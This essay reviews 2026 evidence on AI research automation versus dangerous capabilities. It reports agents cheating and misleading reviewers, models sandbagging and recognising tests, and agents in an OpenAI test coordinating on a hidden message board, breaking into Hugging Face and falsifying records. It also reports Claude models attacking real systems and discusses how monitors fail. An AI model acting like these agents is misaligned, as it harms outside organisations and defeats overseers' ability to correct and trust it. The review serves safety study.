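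A monitor found that these agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score through random variation, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods in the main results came from an attempt that the monitor had caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

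Chen, Wen and Kirchner called an earlier version of the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well. The authors say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect this kind of research to slow down, because some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and agents cannot test hundreds of ideas against those in a weekend.

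### How honest research can produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when no reliable benchmark exists. At each step of their chain of agents, the research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of whether the next agent is scheming. In the early stages, agents optimise measures that people have chosen, roughly as Claude did in these experiments, while people decide how far the results apply and combine them into the assessment. Later, agents also invent the measures and write the assessments, and people review the work much as a funding body reviews the projects it funds. If an agent invents a flawed measure, every later study that relies on it has the same flaw.

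Bowkis and colleagues focus on assessments that are convincing but wrong, a failure the developer would not notice. If nobody finds a way to align the next agent, by contrast, the developer will at least know that.

Human research contains hidden errors too, but the paper gives several reasons why AI errors may be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. And because copies of a model share the same training, one copy may not notice another's mistakes. This last problem could affect the August experiment, in which Claude models did the research, approved the code, looked for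 cheating, and both ran and judged the audits.

Even if each result is sound as far as it goes, people can combine the results wrongly. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and runs several studies to find out. A model that is not scheming passes every study. A scheming model has a 50% chance of passing a study whose main assumption is true, but always passes if the assumption is false. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If the model passes n studies, the probability that it is scheming is

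P = 0.2F / (0.2F + 0.8)

where F is the probability that a scheming model would pass all n. If every study makes a different assumption, and these are independent, F = 0.55ⁿ. If all the studies make the same assumption, F = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Studies passed | Risk if assumptions are independent | Risk if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
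| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

A developer who wrongly treats the ten studies as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 39. Another 90 studies would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the chance that the shared assumption is false. Testing the assumption would help far more. If testing reduced that chance from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten studies would fall to about 0.3%.

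These numbers are invented, but the jailbreak runs had a similar problem. The three teams scored 453 methods in total, and thousands more scores on the same benchmarks would not have shown that the gains were limited to those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues discovered this by testing on different benchmarks. Such a check is harder for scheming, because no benchmark directly measures whether a model is scheming.

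Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for such work. One is to train them on easier tasks and learn to predict how the skill will carry over to harder ones. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but existing methods don't provide a way to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are correlated.

People may also give less weight to AI research because they know it contains hidden errors. That would make false confidence less likely but reduce the benefit of automation. If a developer trusts a thousand AI studies only as much as ten human ones, it has gained the equivalent of ten human studies.

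### Which lower edge AI has reached

AI is now capable enough to be useful for pipeline automation, at least on problems for which people have built several good benchmarks. In the most advanced stage of pipeline automation that Hobbhahn describes, agents do both the narrow conceptual work and the experiments, while people steer the process and verify the results. The August experiment closely matches this stage.

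Research automation is more demanding. Hobbhahn's stages begin with well-defined projects that take an AI half an hour, followed by loosely defined ones that take eight hours or more. In the final stage, projects last for months and produce ideas as good as a top researcher's. The Anthropic agents worked for days, but only on precisely defined problems.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August experiment, the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

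The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They had no leaderboard to show them when a method had failed and they should try another, so they had to judge the quality of their research themselves, and they did this badly.

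Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with it. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 had not reached the window's lower edge for research automation, though newer models may do better.

The overall speedup to alignment research from pipeline automation depends on how many problems people can turn into pipelines. If half of the work is suitable and agents do it instantly, the field can move at most twice as fast. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. Hobbhahn recommends that researchers define projects and develop measures that are hard to game before more capable models arrive, so that they can use each new model for safety work as soon as it is ready.

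## Tests of whether research skill arrives before dangerous skills

Evaluators test models for research skill and for several dangerous skills that could close the window. The results are not encouraging, because they suggest that some dangerous skills arrived before research skill. Models outscored biologists with PhDs on written questions in early 2024 and began completing expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, but they did not clearly beat experts at designing AI experiments until 2026. However, each test covers only part of a dangerous ability, and a model could pass many of them without being able to cause a catastrophe.

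### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental research taste, which is how well a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

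Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's compute / model's compute

If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

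The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, which helps a developer that is short of chips.

The models did not invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a major component missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the test may leave too little room for invention.

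The tasks were also much easier to check than most alignment research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores. The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In their strongest attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In alignment research, this habit would produce the kind of hidden error that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

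In TasteVal, people chose the problems. A November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested broader judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both weaknesses matter for alignment research, which needs good evaluations and careful conceptual work.

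Anthropic's TASTE test measures judgement about safety research. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Working alone for longer

A research project may take months, and so may a serious attack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how difficult a task a model can complete by how long the same task takes a person. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

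P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is h, because a task with t = h gives it an even chance of success. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

A model's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model spends on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also cannot do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

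AI time horizons have grown faster than METR's staff expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is near the limit of what the test can measure, because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

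METR then added longer tasks. In its November update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37 hours.

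Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks and then climbs steadily. Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete tenfold, from three minutes to 30, was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again, to five hours.

Greater autonomy brings both the start and the end of the window closer, since a model that can do a week's worth of research on its own can probably do a week's worth of work on an attack. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. These weaknesses limit agents more in alignment research than in much of hacking, where an attempt to break in either works or doesn't.

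### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is the dangerous skill with the best recent evidence, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as a way to reduce the risks of broad access.

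The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

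The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks on which both models scored close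 to the maximum.

The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. One of the toughest tests was curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

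Limiting access to a model works only until others can get a similar one. In July, AISI found that the hacking skills of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap holds for Mythos Preview, the restriction gave defenders about half a year.

### Research that is also an attack

Some research skills are themselves dangerous skills, and cryptography has the clearest examples. In July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving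 the strength of a 128-bit key, for instance, cuts the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

The attack on HAWK made the world safer because nobody had deployed HAWK, but a similar attack on a system in use could have been used to cause harm. In November, an internal Claude model produced four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods that includes HAWK. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current US standards.

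A developer could not easily have trained a model to write the three reassuring papers without also enabling it to write the fourth. Some alignment research is also hard to teach a model without teaching it dangerous skills. For example, testing whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving AI requires working out how an AI might get past it.

### Help with biological weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers models released up to October 2025, so newer models may well do better. Models first beat people with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the PhD holders. Models overtook experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024 and began writing workable instructions for experiments later that year.

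Making a weapon takes much more than answering questions well, so AISI also studied what people without a scientific background could do with a model's help. Their odds of writing workable instructions for a difficult procedure were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet. The absolute effect depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, this odds ratio would mean 54% with AI, but if 2% succeeded, it would mean only about 9%. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That is more worrying than any quiz score, although a supervised laboratory task is still far from making a weapon in secret.

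Safeguards have improved too. AISI bypassed them on every system it tested, but for biological questions this took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards, so for biological misuse, the upper edge of the window may depend less on the best-protected model than on the most capable open-weight one.

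### Self-replication and escape from control

A model that could copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running might survive its developer's attempt to shut it down. AISI tests parts of this ability separately, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

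Models were best at the early steps of getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. A real attempt would need every step to work without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. These tests also show only what a model can do when told to, and AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate on their own.

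### The order of arrival

| Ability | Earlier milestone | Latest result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Opus 4.8 at 0.84 times the expert baseline, first half of 2026 | Opus 5.5 at 2.3 times the baseline, October 2026 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Choosing problems; work that is hard to score |
| Long autonomous work | Five-hour tasks, January 2026 (Cotra) | Tasks of about a working week, November 2026 (Faisal) | Messy work that depends on context |
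| Hacking | First expert-level tasks, 2025 (AISI) | Both simulated network attacks completed, May 2026 (AISI) | Active defenders |
| Help with biological weapons | Better than PhDs on written questions, early 2024 (AISI) | 4.7 times the odds of workable instructions for novices, December 2025 (AISI) | Making a weapon without getting caught |
| Self-replication or evasion of shutdown | Under 5% on simplified tasks, early 2023 (AISI) | Over 60%, summer 2025 (AISI) | The whole sequence, undetected |

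Biology is the only dangerous skill that clearly passed an expert baseline long before research skill did, and that baseline was for answering questions. Hacking and experimental research arrived too close together to tell which came first. Opus 4.8's multiplier of 0.84 has a confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.78, so the model may already have matched the best experts at experimental research at about the time Mythos Preview was breaking into simulated networks.

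Models became useful for some alignment work, such as the well-defined problems in Anthropic's experiments, while their hacking was still manageable with limits on access. The table therefore doesn't prove that there is no window, though critics who expect none can fairly point out that dangerous skills emerged before research skill matured. Models have yet to show good judgement on open-ended research, and the progress this requires will probably also make them better at hacking.

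### Company thresholds

AI companies try to decide in advance how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during the development of a Critical one.

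For self-improvement, High means roughly that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Such a model would also be very useful for alignment research, so the ability that the framework treats as a warning sign is almost the same one that opens the window. One sign of a Critical model is that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months in a row. METR estimates that Anthropic's speed has doubled since October 2025, which is well short of a fivefold gain, though it is measured from a later baseline.

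Developers began treating models as past some of these thresholds in 2025. That May, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking in February 2026. METR noted that Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models may also have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI research.

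The window may still be open, because a High rating only means that a developer needs countermeasures. The thresholds are partly precautionary, since both companies acted on biology before they had proof that their models could give that much help.

### From a test score to a catastrophe

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out a model's full ability. AISI spent two weeks improving a hacking agent's tools and instructions, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points with the same underlying model. Attackers could have much longer to experiment. To keep results comparable over time, AISI also limits how much text a model can process in its standard hacking tests, and it says this limit makes the tests understate what the newest models can do.

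Models might also hide their abilities. AISI found that some can deliberately underperform when told to, and that its methods for detecting this worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task. By December 2025 it had not found any model doing so unprompted. A model that recognises a test has a better chance of underperforming undetected, and Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview often recognised tests without mentioning it. Despite AISI's precautions, an AI agent it placed in a closed test environment in April 2026 worked out the institute's name and identified one of the people running the test.

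Cheating creates the opposite problem, because it can raise a score. All five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests took forbidden shortcuts. When testers asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models admitted it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. METR could not give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in METR's tests. Cheating can also be a sign of danger. During a routine AISI hacking test in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission.

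The tests also quickly become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard hacking suite on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure how much better the next model is. The best models had nearly mastered every public benchmark Epoch AI could find for detecting flaws in source code. Evaluators are therefore measuring ability less precisely at the levels where a small increase might matter most.

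The upper edge of the window depends on how well people defend against a model as well as on what the model can do, so even a perfect measurement of the model would not locate it. A model that takes over an unguarded test network might fail against an alert security team, or it might succeed because a thousand copies attack at once. AISI plans to test models on actively monitored networks where people or systems respond to attacks as they happen. These tests would measure some of the defenses along with the model.

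## Incidents and risk reports on which danger comes first

Real incidents involve defenders, careless mistakes and attackers with something to gain, which the tests mostly leave out. Incidents are therefore better evidence than tests about whether countermeasures work. By December 2026 there were hundreds of documented incidents, none of them a catastrophe.

The window could close because people misuse AI, because AI acts against its developers' intent, or because AI disrupts society so much that people can no longer respond to it. Which danger comes first matters for policy, because a developer keeping a model to itself helps if the danger comes from public access, but not if it comes from the model itself.

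### People misusing AI

Misuse closes the window once someone could use a model they can access to cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and people could not rely on safeguards or other defences to prevent it.

The best evidence so far concerns hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product could no longer detect it. Defenders have long slowed attackers down by blocking their known tools, but blocking is much less useful when attackers can rebuild those tools this way. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about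 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The attackers in these cases did not have the best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models, which have stronger safeguards. That is mildly reassuring about the safeguards, but it also means weaker models were enough to do this much damage.

Governments and security companies reported more attacks in the autumn. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four of the attacks succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Google's analysts found an attack system that exploited known flaws without human input (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Microsoft investigated an attack on an internet provider in which the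 intruders compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. The agency thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The AI agents were also easy to detect, though future ones may not be. For this kind of attack, when the window closes depends more on how quickly ordinary organisations adopt existing defences than on the invention of new ones.

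The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or may credibly have used it. Of these, 27 are from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

These figures count published reports, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. The number could have grown because attacks increased, investigators got better at recognising AI's involvement, or journalists became more interested. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Success rates are unreliable too, since victims are less likely to notice an attack that fails. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable. Case reports are equally weak evidence about severity. They seldom establish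 what the attackers could have done without AI, and a large theft of data does not show that the same people could shut down a power grid.

Evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing such weapons, but it did not accuse any of them of intending harm. In one case, its filters blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that would make a virus spread more easily. The requests came through a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to send a request to a competitor's model if Claude refused it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. One company's safeguards may achieve little if another company's model will do the same work.

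Safeguards also fail when they are not switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with its models (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

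Hacking is likely to give more warning than biological attacks. Computers are attacked constantly, so defenders can watch the attacks get worse. Defenders also have a rough idea of when a dangerous ability will spread, because AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. A biological attack might come without smaller ones first. The only warning could be a few suspicious conversations, which the developer would never see if the attacker had downloaded the model.

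### AI agents attack Hugging Face

Misalignment closes the window once AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intent and the developers could not reliably stop them. The most serious evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. They ran on several models with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these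 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

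The agents were trying to get a better score. They had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. To get results that would help the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent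 posted "GO".

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before it understood them:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet | One team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service, then rebuilt the message board after losing it | Repaired the service and resumed testing, without grasping what the message board meant |
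| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had no monitoring of the agents' reasoning on this test |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The first message came 68 days before the alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, which means that in July the company was protecting its public products better than its own research. Both findings suggest that countermeasures can still work on models at this level, although OpenAI made them in hindsight.

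In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the record show a different action from the one they took, which is a bad sign for monitoring. The cases METR found were small tests meant to fool the automated grader rather than people, and the agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning. This was cheating rather than scheming, since the agents did not hide a long-term aim from OpenAI. But an agent with such an aim could use the same ability, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated examples.

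The investigation was also limited because METR relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and could not run the main model itself. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident therefore shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would.

It is especially relevant to automated alignment research, which puts AI agents in a similar position. The agents in Anthropic's experiments also worked for days to improve a score, shared their findings in a forum, and sometimes cheated. OpenAI's agents had a much more dangerous skill and built their forum without permission, but a developer that automates its alignment research will want thousands of capable agents to work together for long periods. Some of the problems it gives them will turn out to have no solution.

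### Anthropic's incidents and its risk report

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The causes were more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were in fact online because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the test.

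The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
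- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models but warns against concluding much from three cases that differed in many ways. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is fair for most of what happened, though less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising the truth.

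Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves, because most of those runs may never have brought it near a real target and the search could have missed cases. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Across all the major developers, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*), but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

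In August, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

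Its case for "low" depends on the claim that the models are bad at doing harm covertly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical review, agrees that this is probably true for now, and notes Anthropic's own admission that many of its other claims would fail if it were false. Part of the case is that a model would have to attempt harm many times to succeed, and monitors would catch at least one attempt. If monitors have an independent chance d of catching each attempt, the probability that they miss all n attempts is

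P(missed) = (1 − d)ⁿ.

If d is 10%, the chance of missing all 30 attempts is about 4%. But if the monitors are not running where the attempts take place, as in OpenAI's test, d is zero and every attempt goes undetected. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic overlooked its own three incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Catching an attempt is also not enough if the people who see it do not understand what it means, as happened at OpenAI in May.

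Mowshowitz also objects that the report focuses on models that intend to cause harm, for example by sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's agents did most of their harm as a by-product of trying to get a high score. A more capable group of agents could do far more damage in the same way, without seeking power.

### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be about as costly as the worst natural disasters, but far short of disempowering humanity.

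This would close the window as early as March to September 2027. Amodei did not explain how he arrived at the dates, and he was describing a possibility, not what he thought most likely. The warning also depends on models becoming more capable without becoming better aligned. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, which may help.

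The warning still marked a large change in his position. In January, Amodei (2026) had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much more significant action against AI risk would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By September he wanted developers to slow the growth of capability. He attributed the change to the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, and to the speed at which AI was improving AI.

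Later warnings may be harder to recognize. The July agents planned their attack in plain language on a message board, but a model that had learned to hide its reasoning would leave less evidence. A faster model would also give people less time to act on that evidence.

### Disruption that leaves society unable to respond

The window could also close without an attack. AI is manageable partly because governments can regulate it, voters can object to it and companies can switch it off. If people lost those powers, the countermeasures would weaken even if no model became more dangerous. In the formula for the window's length, u (the rate at which countermeasures raise the upper edge) would be negative, so the upper edge would fall while the frontier rose.

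Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the main argument for this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, those in charge have less reason to respond to what ordinary people want, much as governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep influence in others. For instance, people who have lost economic power will find it harder to influence laws.

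This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition would still push owners to replace more people. Alignment research in the usual sense would therefore not prevent it. The main weakness of the argument is that people would have years to notice and respond. They could vote for redistribution while their votes still count, and well-aligned AI could help them understand what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions people would use to respond are among those AI would be changing.

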